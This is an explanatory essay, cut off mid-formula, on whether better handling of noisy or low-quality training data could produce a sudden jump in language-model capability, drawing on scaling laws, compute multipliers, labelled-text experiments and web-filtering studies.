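# Could better use of low-quality training data cause a sudden jump in AI capability?

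## What counts as low-quality data and what counts as a sudden jump

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large collections of text and, increasingly, from practice tasks that a computer can grade. Much of this material is poor. Web pages often duplicate other pages, contain errors, or surround their content with menus and advertising. Graders for practice tasks can reward wrong answers. Developers discard some of the poor material, repair some and train on the rest. Researchers disagree about how much more capable models could become through better use of this material, and about whether the improvement would be gradual or sudden.

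One reply to Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), an essay against the idea that AI systems will repeat the explosive rise of human civilisation, suggested how a sudden gain could happen. Once a model understands enough to work out for itself which text to trust, everything on the internet becomes far more useful to it. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argues for gradual progress instead, because developers improve their practice tasks all the time and the steady trend of AI progress already includes the gains.

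### How models learn from data

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model reads text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p) over the text, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero if the model always gives the correct token a probability of 1, and about 10.8 if it always spreads probability evenly over 50,000 tokens.

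Loss falls in a regular way as training grows, and researchers describe the fall with a fitted formula, a scaling law. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols on the right are constants that researchers fit to experiments. E is the loss that no model can remove, since text is never wholly predictable. The computing work comes to about 6ND arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

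Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The task and its grader together make up an RL environment. The model doesn't need a written correct answer to copy, so the results depend heavily on the grader.

### Low-quality data

Low-quality data is data that teaches a given model little per token for a given use. Data can be low quality for several different reasons. Random noise, such as a list of scrambled passwords, has no pattern, so a model can only memorise it. Repeated text can teach little even if it is excellent, because the thousandth copy of an article adds almost nothing to the first. Irrelevant text has patterns that a model can learn but its users will never need. False statements are harder to catch, because a widespread error is as predictable as a fact, so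 learning it lowers the model's loss even though it makes the model's answers worse. In RL, the equivalent problem is a badly graded task, where the grader passes a program that does not work or fails one that does, and the model learns from the wrong grade.

These faults differ in how much useful information they leave. No method can extract any from a random string, and extra copies add nothing new. But an irrelevant page can be valuable for a different use, and a false page is still evidence of what people believe and how they argue. A badly graded task becomes a good one once someone fixes the grader. Real pages also mix the faults, so a correct explanation may be surrounded by advertising. If poor data holds a lot of unused value, it is in these recoverable kinds, including mixed pages.

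The definition mentions a model and a use because quality is not a property that a document has by itself. Sang Michael Xie argues this in *What is data quality?* (2024) by considering the alternatives. Scoring each document separately doesn't capture how documents combine. If the top-scoring document exists in a million copies, a developer who picks the million best documents gets the same one a million times. Removing duplicates fixes that case but not the general problem. Scoring whole data sets, by training a model on each and testing it, takes a lot of compute, and the result depends partly on which documents happened to be sampled. It also ignores scaling laws, which describe how larger and smaller samples from one source give predictably related results.

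Xie therefore assigns quality to the process that generates the data. In symbols, the quality of a process P at budget b is

Q(P, b) = the average of S(D) over data sets D drawn from P at budget b

where S(D) is the score, on the tasks that matter, of a model trained on D. The model design, the training procedure and the tasks all stay fixed. The budget has to appear in the formula because a sensible developer changes the process with it, and filters more strictly when there is room for less text.

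Whether data is worth keeping may also depend on the size of the model. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment on the writer Dwarkesh Patel's website, suggests that small models gain a lot from careful selection because they have little capacity to waste, whereas a large model may do better with a bigger, lower-quality collection. A strict filter would leave so little text that the large model would have to make dozens of full passes, or epochs, over it. The experiment used only small models, so the claim about large ones is still a conjecture.

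If quality means a good score on the tasks that matter, as Xie defines it, the natural way to raise it is to choose data that resembles the tests, which researchers normally regard as leaking the test into the training data. Xie is fairly relaxed about this, reasoning that the real test is what users do with the model, but recommends setting aside a second set of tests. The problem is more serious for anyone measuring gains from data, because part of a measured gain may be a closer fit to one benchmark.

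A developer's data can also fall short in ways other than quality. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes quantity, quality and coverage. Greater quantity means more of what the developer already has, such as more coding tasks of the same difficulty. Higher quality means data that is better on average for teaching the same skills, so filtering counts as a quality gain. Better coverage means adding knowledge or skills that the data lacks altogether. For example, a developer may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of anyone building one.

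Filtering cannot add coverage, and it can reduce it, because a badly spelled forum post may be the only account of some obscure repair. A method that let a model learn from the post without picking up its errors would provide coverage that no amount of cleaner text on other subjects could.

### Compute multipliers and data multipliers

Researchers usually express the value of a better method as a compute multiplier, which is how many times more computing work the old method would need to match the new one. Anson Ho explains the idea in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for the research group Epoch AI. On a graph of capability against training compute, a better method shifts the curve to the left, and the multiplier is the size of that shift.

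*Pretraining progress is mostly data* shows how to measure a jump in capability. It trained models at five budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten benchmarks. It then took a score that the reference method reached at some budget and divided that budget by the smallest budget at which the new method reached the same score.

A data multiplier is how many times as much data the old method would need to match the new one. If the new method makes each token worth k tokens under the old method, kD replaces D in the scaling law. At the same model size, the old method would need k times as many tokens. Training compute is about 6ND, so the old method would also need k times as much compute, and the data and compute multipliers would both equal k.

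The compute multiplier and the data multiplier diverge when text runs short. Suppose a model's data term B/D^β is twice its size term A/N^α, and a new method halves the data term. If no more text is available, the old method can only enlarge the model, and no finite model would match the new method's loss. The compute multiplier is therefore infinite, while the data multiplier is about 10 for β = 0.3.

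Compute multipliers can change with scale. Epoch AI's essay cites small experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had a compute multiplier of 6.3 over an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Multipliers also depend on which compute is counted. If a large model writes or sorts the training text for a small one, and the large model's compute is left out, the multiplier will be too high.

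### Three meanings of "sudden"

"Sudden" can refer to a threshold in training, where a small further change in some input takes a skill from nearly absent to largely present. That input might be the mixing ratio, the share of tokens that comes from one source. "Sudden" can also refer to a large gap between successive models, which users notice at release. Or it can refer to a trend break, where progress over calendar time becomes clearly faster than the earlier trend predicted.

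A threshold need not produce either of the others. If a model learns drug dosages only once medical text exceeds some share of its training data, the developer may discover this in cheap trial runs and include enough medical text long before any release. A model also has thousands of skills, and if their thresholds differ, its average performance can rise smoothly even though each skill appears abruptly.

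A large gap between models can also occur without a threshold, simply because one developer waited longer or spent more. It may take months to tell whether the gap also marks a break in the trend. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay from spring 2026, discusses one such case, using figures read from a graph by eye. Anthropic had scored its own models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Claude Mythos Preview, announced two months after Claude Opus 4.6, scored about 8 points higher, a gain that had previously taken around six months. Nine days later Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which returned to the earlier trend. That made Mythos Preview look like an outlier, and the essay says it probably was.

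The evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the increase. The baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This is a trend break at one developer, but its size is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models.

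A gap and a trend break can also occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared models from before and after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On three of four measures, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models had. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. The three that did focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to mark automatically.

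A trend can also break without a large gap between any two releases. The capabilities index has lately risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If that rate doubled and a developer released a model every month, each release would add just over 2 points, less than the 7 points that a release every six months adds at the original rate.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can rank models without measuring the distance between them, so a small rise in score may reflect a very large gain in ability, or the reverse. Converting a gain into months of ordinary progress partly solves this problem, because time and computation have proper units.

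### How many months a multiplier is worth

The conversion uses effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines its growth between two models as the factor by which developers would have had to scale up compute to match the later model with the earlier one's algorithms. Effective compute therefore grows both when developers buy more chips and when they find better methods. Let g be its normal growth per year. After t months it has grown by g^(t/12). A multiplier of m is worth the time at which g^(t/12) = m, which gives

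months saved = 12 × ln(m) / ln(g)

In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold gain in effective compute equals about half a year of progress. A full year is then a factor of 16, so g = 16. At that rate, a method that multiplies effective compute by 1.5 saves less than two months, one that multiplies it by 4 saves six months, and one that multiplies it by 16 saves a year.

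Newer estimates of g fall on both sides of this. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more investment and 3 for better algorithms, and rounds the product down to 10, which it calls conservative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts annual growth at about 5x for training compute and 2x to 6x for algorithmic efficiency, which together imply a g of 10 to 30. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho's best guess for all software progress is 10x a year, with a range of 2x to 50x. Combined with the same 5x growth in compute, his best guess implies a g of about 50. In a slow case, if training compute grew only as fast as the computing power of new AI chips, 2.5x a year by Epoch AI's count, and software improved by 2x a year, g would be 5.

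| Compute multiplier | Months saved, g = 5 | g = 10 | g = 16 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 4x | 10.3 | 7.2 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| 16x | 20.7 | 14.4 | 12.0 | 8.5 |

A tenfold disagreement about yearly growth, g, changes the months saved by a factor of only about 2.4. The size of the multiplier matters more, and small multipliers save little time under any of these assumptions.

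The formula applies only to what a method adds beyond normal progress. Better data already contributes to g, quite possibly a large part of it, so an ordinary year's improvement in data counts as saving no time. A one-time multiplier moves the trend line forward without making it steeper. To double the pace for a year at g = 16, new methods would have to contribute an extra factor of 16 that year, and another factor of 16 the next year for the faster pace to continue.

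### Three conditions for a jump

Better use of poor data can cause a large gap between models only if three conditions hold. A lasting break in the trend would also require new sources of unused value to keep becoming available.

For better use of low-quality data to cause a sudden jump, that data must still hold a lot of unused value. If g = 16, a gain worth a year of progress requires a sixteenfold multiplier beyond what developers would have achieved anyway. That multiplier has to be measured at the scale of the largest models, on tests that the data doesn't simply imitate.

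One method must release most of that value at once. Ten improvements of 1.32x also multiply to 16x, but if they come a few months apart, each adds only about five weeks of progress and would not stand out on a graph.

A sudden jump also requires that developers have not already gained most of the value gradually from weaker versions of the method, which usually come first. If developers have several models that judge text fairly well before they have one that judges it perfectly, and they use each model to clean the data for the next, most of the gain will already be part of the ordinary trend when the perfect one arrives.

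## The argument that a model could suddenly learn which of its training text to trust

In April 2023 Pope argued that human abilities grew so fast once culture appeared because humans could pass on some of what they learned, whereas most of what an animal learns dies with it. Pope roughly estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only a ten-thousandth of that learning is passed on, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than evolution does. Pope doesn't expect a similar jump in AI, because developers don't lose most of their models' learning in this way. They already use most of their computing power to train one large model, rather than millions of small ones that they then delete.

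A commenter on the essay accepted this account of human history but doubted that it settles the question for AI. Models might still get a boost from culture, and a larger one than early humans got, because the internet now holds an enormous stock of culture that models use badly. This stock is an overhang, an unused resource that could quickly become capability once there is a method for using it.

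A model is trained on nearly everything, and pretraining rewards it equally for predicting a careful textbook and a confident crank's writing, so it learns to imitate both. The commenter argues that as the model's understanding grows, it becomes able to tell sound text from text that is "dumb or subtly off", and expects this better judgement to spread to everything the model has read. The effect would be massive because the model has read so much. The commenter sees the scientific revolution as the closest historical parallel, because science needs at least some people who know why a method works, while many traditions worked without anyone understanding them.

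### The comparison with children

The commenter expects a threshold because of how children learn. A young child absorbs whatever is around. At some point the child understands enough to start choosing what to learn, and good choices make later choices better, so a small difference in the ability to learn can become a large difference in knowledge. Two pupils may score 95% and 100% on the same tests at age ten. If the second is slightly more curious and a slightly better judge of books, the gap widens every year, and by the end of university the second may have mastered several technical fields while the first has few useful skills.

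The commenter also imagines copies of a 12-year-old spending a thousand years of subjective time reading the whole internet. They would probably produce little of value. Copies of the same person at 19 might well fail too, but they would have some chance of producing something extremely useful, because they might be mature enough to plan their reading and divide up the work.

The comparison is imperfect because a child who learns to judge books gains mainly by choosing the next one, and a model in ordinary pretraining has no such choice. The developer fixes the collection and the order, and the model uses about as much computation on a proof as on a cookie notice. Another participant in the discussion illustrated this waste with a thought experiment. Suppose you have a week to come up with a good AI experiment. You can spend it reading randomly chosen papers at exactly one second per word,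 or you can read, reread and think as you like. Almost anyone would get further the second way.

The participant who argued against a sudden jump conceded this, and also that a system would improve explosively if it learned as efficiently as a person from 10 trillion tokens, which is over 300,000 years of reading at one token per second. But current training is inefficient in many ways, and this participant saw no reason to expect bigger leaps in fixing this inefficiency than in fixing the others. Both sides agreed that a great deal of value is going unused, but they disagreed about how fast anyone could get at it.

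Another objection is that better judgement may improve a model's abilities only to a limited extent. People of moderate intelligence can understand scientific reasoning and apply it quite well, at least when their biases don't interfere. Exceptionally intelligent people are still much better at pure mathematics, and this doesn't seem to be because they understand scientific method better. If that is right, a model that suddenly learned how to weigh evidence would improve, but that alone would not make it superhuman.

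### How better judgement could reach what a model has already read

A trained model does not reread its training data. Training adjusted its parameters a little for each batch of text, and the model retains none of that text except the passages it memorised. A model that becomes a better judge of its sources keeps everything it learned from bad ones until some further process corrects it. The essay *sharp left turn discourse an opinionated review* similarly describes current systems as able to build up knowledge only within the text in front of them or while developers are training them.

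The most obvious process is for the model to score every document and the developer to train a successor on the ones that score well. The extra computation is manageable. Training a model with N parameters takes roughly 6N operations per token, of which about 2N go to reading the token and the rest to working out how to adjust the parameters. Scoring a whole collection with a model of the same size therefore takes about a third as much computation as training on it, and a scorer with a tenth of the parameters takes about a thirtieth. All of the gain would arrive when the successor was ready, and it would look like a large gap between models, although the developer would have known for months that it was coming.

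A model can also reread its training text and write notes that record what is accurate, correct errors and compare conflicting accounts. Further training on the notes would put the new judgement into the parameters without starting from scratch. If the notes are a tenth as long as the originals, then reading the originals, writing the notes and training on them takes about 2.8N operations per original token, a little under half the compute of the first training run. One participant in the discussion thought that it was usually fairly easy to train a model to retain the results of its reasoning. Another suspected that changing the parameters can do things that no amount of text in the model's context can. The model would produce the notes in batches, so a developer could start to benefit long before it finished.

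A model could reason about which sources to trust when it answers a question, which needs no further training. If a user asks about a disputed drug, the model recalls several conflicting accounts, works out which came from careful sources and answers accordingly. This is closest to what the commenter describes, because one improvement in judgement would apply to every subject straight away. But the model can only judge what it has stored, so better judgement will not recover a fact that it failed to learn because there was too much poor text. A search tool can fetch the original page, but the model then has to read a few documents afresh, which takes extra compute every time a user asks.

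A fourth possibility is that the model develops judgement partway through pretraining, which changes how it learns from the remaining text. This is the most favourable case for a sudden jump, because the developer has no chance to use the judgement in an earlier model. Suppose the judgement appears all at once after T tokens, and each later token is worth 16 ordinary ones. A run that stops at T tokens gains nothing, but a run of 2T tokens gets T + 16T = 17T tokens' worth of learning, 8.5 times what it would otherwise get. Doubling the run would therefore produce an extra gain worth about nine months of progress, if effective compute normally grows 16x a year. This result depends on the model acquiring the judgement abruptly and making full use of it.

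### Collecting the gain in instalments

The commenter who most directly addresses speed accepts that a model learning which of its training text to trust could in principle cause a sudden jump in capability. But the commenter doesn't expect the data to produce a big jump if developers use each model to filter or generate the training text for the next one.

A hypothetical case shows how much it matters whether the gain comes all at once or gradually. Suppose perfect sorting has a compute multiplier of 16x, and effective compute normally grows by 16x a year. If nobody sorts anything until a perfect judge exists, the gain is worth 12 months of progress all at once. If five generations of models each collect an equal share, each gains a factor of about 1.74 (the fifth root of 16), worth 2.4 months. With a new generation every six months, each of those releases would bring 8.4 months' worth of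 progress instead of six. This is a real acceleration while it lasts, if it comes on top of the usual gains from better data.

Equal shares are an assumption, and early judges may produce more than an equal share of the gain. Suppose one document in 16 is sound, text is plentiful, and the value of a collection is proportional to the fraction of its documents that are sound. Suppose also that a judge keeps 90% of the sound documents and some percentage of the bad ones. The table shows the gain as the percentage of bad documents kept falls.

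| Bad documents let through | Share of kept text that is sound | Multiplier | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 6% | 1x | 0 |
| 50% | 11% | 1.7x | 2.3 |
| 10% | 38% | 6x | 7.8 |
| 1% | 86% | 13.7x | 11.3 |
| None | 100% | 16x | 12 |

Even an unremarkable judge, one that wrongly accepts one bad document in ten, would capture nearly two thirds of the available gain in months. A perfect judge arriving later would add 2.7x, or just over four months. Developers now routinely use models to filter and write training text, so the condition in the reply is met at least for the cruder faults.

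Subtle errors are harder to handle this way. The commenter was thinking of models that can build one insight on another reliably enough that the results don't deteriorate, and small changes in reliability matter a lot there. If a conclusion depends on 100 steps and each is right 99% of the time, the whole chain is right 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it is right 90% of the time. That is close to a threshold for chains of 100 steps, but useful chains come in all lengths. The longest chain a model can complete at least half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate, which gives 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 690 at 0.1%. Halving the error rate doubles that length, so whether ability jumps depends on whether the error rate falls suddenly.

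These gradual gains can also fail to arrive. A model trained on text that repeats the same mistake in thousands of places learns it as a fact, and will give high scores to documents that repeat it. A series of models, each cleaning the text for the next, could preserve the mistake through every generation. To remove it, some model would need evidence from outside that pool of text, such as a calculation or an experiment. One participant in the discussion made the related point that learning from its own output works only where a model is better at recognising good work than at producing it. In chess the result of the game provides a test, and in mathematics a proof is usually easier to check than to find. Much of what people write about history or management has no such test. Useful information in those subjects could go unused for years, until someone finds a way to check the claims. Even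 then, the gains would probably come one subject at a time, since a method for checking claims in chemistry would be of little use in biography.

### Experiments with labelled text

The self-sorting argument assumes that a model can learn more from text that shows signs of being reliable. Researchers have tested this by putting a label in front of some training text and letting the model learn what the label indicates.

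Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Because they had generated the facts at random, they could calculate how many bits of information a model had stored. A model stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times.

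They then added junk to the training data. One eighth of the tokens described the people whose facts they would later test, and the rest described people from a pool of 100 million, far too many for the model to learn. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, as in the clean run, so training took eight times as long. Even so, the model stored as little as a twentieth of what it had stored without the junk.

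| Training text | Appearances of each useful fact | Length of run, clean run = 1 | Useful facts stored, clean run = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful text only | 100 | 1 | 100% |
| 7/8 junk | 100 | 8 | 5% |
| 7/8 junk | 300 | 24 | 33% |
| 7/8 junk | 600 | 48 | 67% |
| 7/8 junk | 1,000 | 80 | 77% |
| 7/8 junk, useful text labelled | 100 | 8 | 50% |
| 7/8 junk, useful text labelled | 300 | 24 | 100% |
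| 7/8 repetitive text about 1,000 people | 100 | 8 | 100% |

The label was a single special token at the start of every useful biography. Nobody told the model what it meant, but at 100 appearances it raised the amount stored tenfold. The results can also be read as compute multipliers. Without labels, a run 80 times as long as the clean one still stored less, so for these facts removing the junk was equivalent to more than 80x the compute. The junk increased reading time by only 8x. With labels, a run 24 times as long matched the clean one, so the label alone was equivalent to more than 3x the compute.

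If ordinary web text behaved like this, perfect sorting would help a great deal, but the experiment probably exaggerates the benefit. The useful and useless biographies looked the same, so until the label was added, nothing in the text showed which people would come up again. Real junk is often recognizable from the text itself. Extra text that repeated facts about only 1,000 people also did no harm, so the damage came from an endless supply of new facts that were not worth learning. The test measured only how many rarely mentioned facts a model could store, and a model can lose many of those without becoming worse at reasoning.

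The experiment weakens the case for waiting until a model is in use to sort its training text. The unlabelled model missed 95% of the useful facts that the clean one stored, and better judgement later could not have recovered them.

Allen-Zhu and Li's label marked facts that recurred, regardless of whether they were true. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing trust. The researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on documents that used meaningless aliases for famous people. Some documents defined an alias, for example by linking "xyz" to Cleopatra. Others contained questions and answers about the alias, such as what xyz did for a living. Every definition began with one of two tags, each a random string of six characters. Definitions with the reliable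 tag always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the training text, while those with the unreliable tag never did. So if the definition linking xyz to Cleopatra had the reliable tag, the answer was that xyz was a queen.

In a second training stage, the model saw new aliases with definitions but no questions. Nothing in this stage rewarded it for treating the two tags differently, and it learned to predict both kinds of definition about equally well. But when the researchers later asked about the new aliases, the model made more use of the definitions with the reliable tag. It had learned to learn more from one source than from another, although nobody had designed the training for this. The difference was small, but it held up over 20 repetitions with different tags and aliases.

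This is a modest version of the fourth route, in which judgement formed during training changes what the model learns from later text. The tags affected how the model learned from new definitions, but the experiment gives no sign that the model revised what it had already absorbed from the unreliable source. It had absorbed some of the unreliable definitions in the first stage, which made its answers slightly worse.

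The model was also learning to trust a source, which is different from recognising a true statement. In one variation the researchers made the tags right only 95% of the time. The model then relied more on false definitions with the good tag than on correct definitions with the bad one, even though the training text contained evidence that the false definitions were wrong. A model that behaved like this on real text would learn readily from a reputable encyclopedia, including its mistakes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar worry about conspiracy theories, whose many consistent retellings could make them look reliable.

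Some of their results remain unexplained. On one test the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one, though this reversed when the researchers merged the two stages. The effect also shrank as they increased the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update, and it practically vanished when one batch held the whole data set. Overall performance fell as well, so batch size may not be the direct cause. The implications for pretraining are unclear, because its batches are very large but hold only a tiny fraction of the data.

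### Source labels in ordinary pretraining

Both of those experiments used artificial text, but *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested labels on ordinary documents. For most of the training run, the method puts information about a document's source, such as its web address, in front of the text. It leaves this information out towards the end so that the model also works without it. The method requires almost no extra computation and sped up pretraining by as much as 33%.

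The compute multiplier is 1.33x if that figure means a third more progress for the same work, or 1.5x if it means the same progress for a third less work. At 16x growth a year, this is equivalent to between five and eight weeks of growth. That is a good gain from adding a web address, but the multiplier is far below the 16x of the invented case. The experiments did not establish why the labels help, or whether the benefit survives the later stages of training that turn a raw model into a product.

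A web address is a crude guide to reliability, since the same forum hosts experts and cranks, and a model that judged each passage separately might gain more. A less encouraging explanation for the modest result is that ordinary models may already infer the source and adjust what they learn, since a model can usually guess from the writing where a page came from. The label would then only make this easier, and today's models would already have some of the value that the commenter expected to arrive later. That would also partly explain why labels helped so much more in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, where the biographies gave no other clue.

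In the same experiments, including a suitable web address in the prompt improved the finished model's answers and reduced harmful output. The model had evidently learned something about which kinds of text appear on which kinds of site, and a user could prompt it to draw on the better kinds. This resembles the route in which the model sorts its training text at the time of use, except that a person judges which text is better.

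### Whether the effect grows gradually

When Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated their main experiment on models of several sizes, the difference between the tags first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was greater in larger models. Part of the reason is that larger models have learned more facts. A model can detect that a definition is wrong only if it has learned, for example, that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom. When the researchers replaced famous people with plain numbers, which require no such knowledge, a far smaller model trained from scratch showed a weak version of the effect. The ability to learn more from a better source therefore seems to appear whenever a model has learned enough to detect that one source fits the rest of its training text better than another, rather than at one particular size.

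*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* likewise found gains across a range of model sizes. All of these models were small by current standards and were given labels. A large model that judged unlabelled passages by their content could behave differently, especially with errors too subtle for any small model to detect.

If the pattern holds for larger models, gains would come more slowly than in the most favourable case, where judgement appeared all at once and doubling the length of a run was enough for a gain of 8.5x. If the value of a token instead doubled each time the run became ten times longer, a 16x increase in that value would take a run 10,000 times as long. Developers would get there over many generations of models.

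## How noise slows learning, and when discarding poor text helps

Handling poor text better could improve a model's performance by no more than the poor text now reduces it. That reduction is easiest to calculate for random errors, and *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) starts from that case to build a scaling law that includes data quality.

### The cost of random errors

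Suppose a model learns to recognise spam from D emails, each labelled as spam or not spam, and a random share η of the labels is wrong. The emails are then worth

D × (1 − 2η)²

correctly labelled ones. To see why, score each spam label as +1 and each other label as −1, and take all the emails that contain a certain word. If the word is a weak sign of spam, their average score is slightly above zero, say t. Flipping a share η of the labels shrinks the average to (1 − 2η)t, but the random variation around it stays about the same. That variation falls only with the square root of the number of emails, so the model needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many emails to detect the weaker signal equally well.

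| Wrong labels | What 1,000 examples are worth | Data needed to make up for the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 640 | 1.6x |
| 25% | 250 | 4x |
| 45% | 10 | 100x |

At 50% the labels are coin tosses, and no amount of data is enough.

The last column also shows the most that cleaning could gain. If one label in ten is wrong, correcting every error gives a data multiplier of 1.6x, and no later cleaning method can add to that. If effective compute grows 16x a year, this gain is worth about two months of growth. Correcting 25% noise would be worth six months, and correcting 45% noise about 20, if all the training data were this noisy.

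A new method could therefore gain most from nearly useless data, especially if there is a lot of it. A developer might have a million clean examples and ten million with 45% of the labels wrong. The poor ones add the equivalent of only 100,000 clean examples. Correcting them all would raise the total from 1.1 million to 11 million, a tenfold gain. But the developer would need a way to find the wrong labels. If a model trained on the clean examples can do this, it has already learned much of what it would learn from the corrected labels.

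### A scaling law that includes quality

Subramanyam and colleagues give each collection a quality Q, which is 1 for clean data and approaches 0 as the data gets worse. Their law is

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ) + E

The formula is the ordinary scaling law with the denominator of the data term multiplied by Q^γ. The derivation assumes that lower quality acts like having less data, so D tokens of quality Q are worth D × g(Q) clean ones. Putting this into the data term gives B/(D × g(Q))^β. If g(Q) is roughly a power of Q, say Q^c, the term becomes B/(D^β × Q^(cβ)), so γ = cβ. The effective amount of data is therefore D × Q^(γ/β).

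They tested the law on two tasks, predicting web text and translating English into German. For web text, they trained small eight-layer models on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens. They damaged between 0% and 50% of the documents by replacing half of the tokens in each with random ones, and defined Q as the share of documents left intact. In the translation data, they blanked out half of the tokens instead. With seven quality levels, three amounts of data and three repeats, this came to 63 training runs per task.

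For web text, damaging half the documents raised the loss from 3.82 to 3.96 at 1 billion tokens and from 3.58 to 3.67 at 10 billion tokens.

| Task | β | γ | γ/β | Effective data when half the documents are damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting web text | 0.396 | 0.401 | 1.01 | 50% |
| Translation | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.69 | 62% |

Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that models tolerate damage better than theory predicts, because γ is well below 1 in both tasks. But γ describes the effect on loss, while the effect on the amount of effective data depends on γ/β. By that measure, only the translation models were unusually tolerant. The web-text models lost effective data in proportion to the damage, as if the damaged documents had contributed nothing to training.

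If half of a web collection of D tokens is damaged, the whole collection is worth D/2 clean tokens, and discarding the damaged half also leaves D/2. Filtering therefore saves the developer half the computing work, but the model learns no more. In translation, discarding would do harm, because the model was still learning something from the damaged sentences. Filtering makes a model better only when there is more text than the developer has the computing power to train on, so that a clean document can replace each damaged one. In the web-text case, that would double the effective data, a gain equal to three months of growth at 16x a year.

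Loss changed smoothly with Q in these experiments, with no sign of a threshold. That is evidence against a sudden gain from making fairly good text slightly better. It is weaker evidence about very poor text, because Q never went below 0.5, and about individual skills, because the tests measured only average loss. Q itself could also rise quickly. If someone found a way to raise it from 0.5 to 1 within a month, the whole gain would be available by the end of that month.

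The law also keeps N and Q in separate terms, so a given fault is equivalent to losing the same share of the training data whether the model is large or small. Subramanyam and colleagues trained only one size of model per task, so they could not check this, and later experiments suggest it is wrong.

### How developers filter the web

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) turn one of its recent crawls into training data. They first extract the text from the web code around it, then remove adult sites and use a small classifier to set aside pages that are not in English. Next, they use rules to reject pages with signs of junk, such as heavy repetition or too few common words. After removing near-duplicates, they score the remaining documents with quality classifiers and keep those above a cut-off.

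The rules discard a lot of text. With only the address and language filters, 42.4 billion tokens remained after duplicates were removed, and a small test model trained on a sample scored 41.8 on a set of benchmarks. Standard rules for rejecting whole documents cut the text to 23.4 billion tokens and raised the score to 44.2. When Gowtham and colleagues instead deleted bad lines and kept the rest of the page where they could, 27.2 billion tokens remained and the score was 45.5. The standard rules had evidently discarded some good text because it was on the same page as bad text.

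Their full pipeline matched the widely used DCLM pipeline with 34% less training compute, a multiplier of about 1.5x. That equals just under two months of growth at 16x a year. Part of the gain may come from a closer fit to the benchmarks they used, because they trained one classifier to find documents that resemble those benchmarks' practice questions.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much raw Common Crawl text five standard filters keep:

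| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
| Not too repetitive | 45.3% |
| In English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, then removal of duplicates and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

Discarding this much text still helps at ordinary training budgets. *TBDFiltering* (2026) found a significant improvement on eight tasks when models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens instead of a random selection. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi et al., 2025) measured a compute multiplier of 4.7x from a classifier alone, on text that had already passed looser filters. That is worth nearly seven months, but the multiplier depends heavily on the test. On one collection, it ranged from 1.8x on a test of common-sense language understanding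 to 10.4x on easy science questions. The classifier favoured documents that resembled ten chosen benchmarks, and on 39 others the resulting model did worse than one trained on DCLM-Baseline.

### What a quality classifier selects

A developer usually trains a quality classifier to tell a small trusted collection, such as good explanations from Reddit, from ordinary web text. It is natural to assume that the web pages it picks resemble the trusted collection. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The data-quality illusion*, show that this is only partly true. An ideal classifier of this kind ranks a document by

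(how common such documents are in the trusted collection) / (how common they are on the web)

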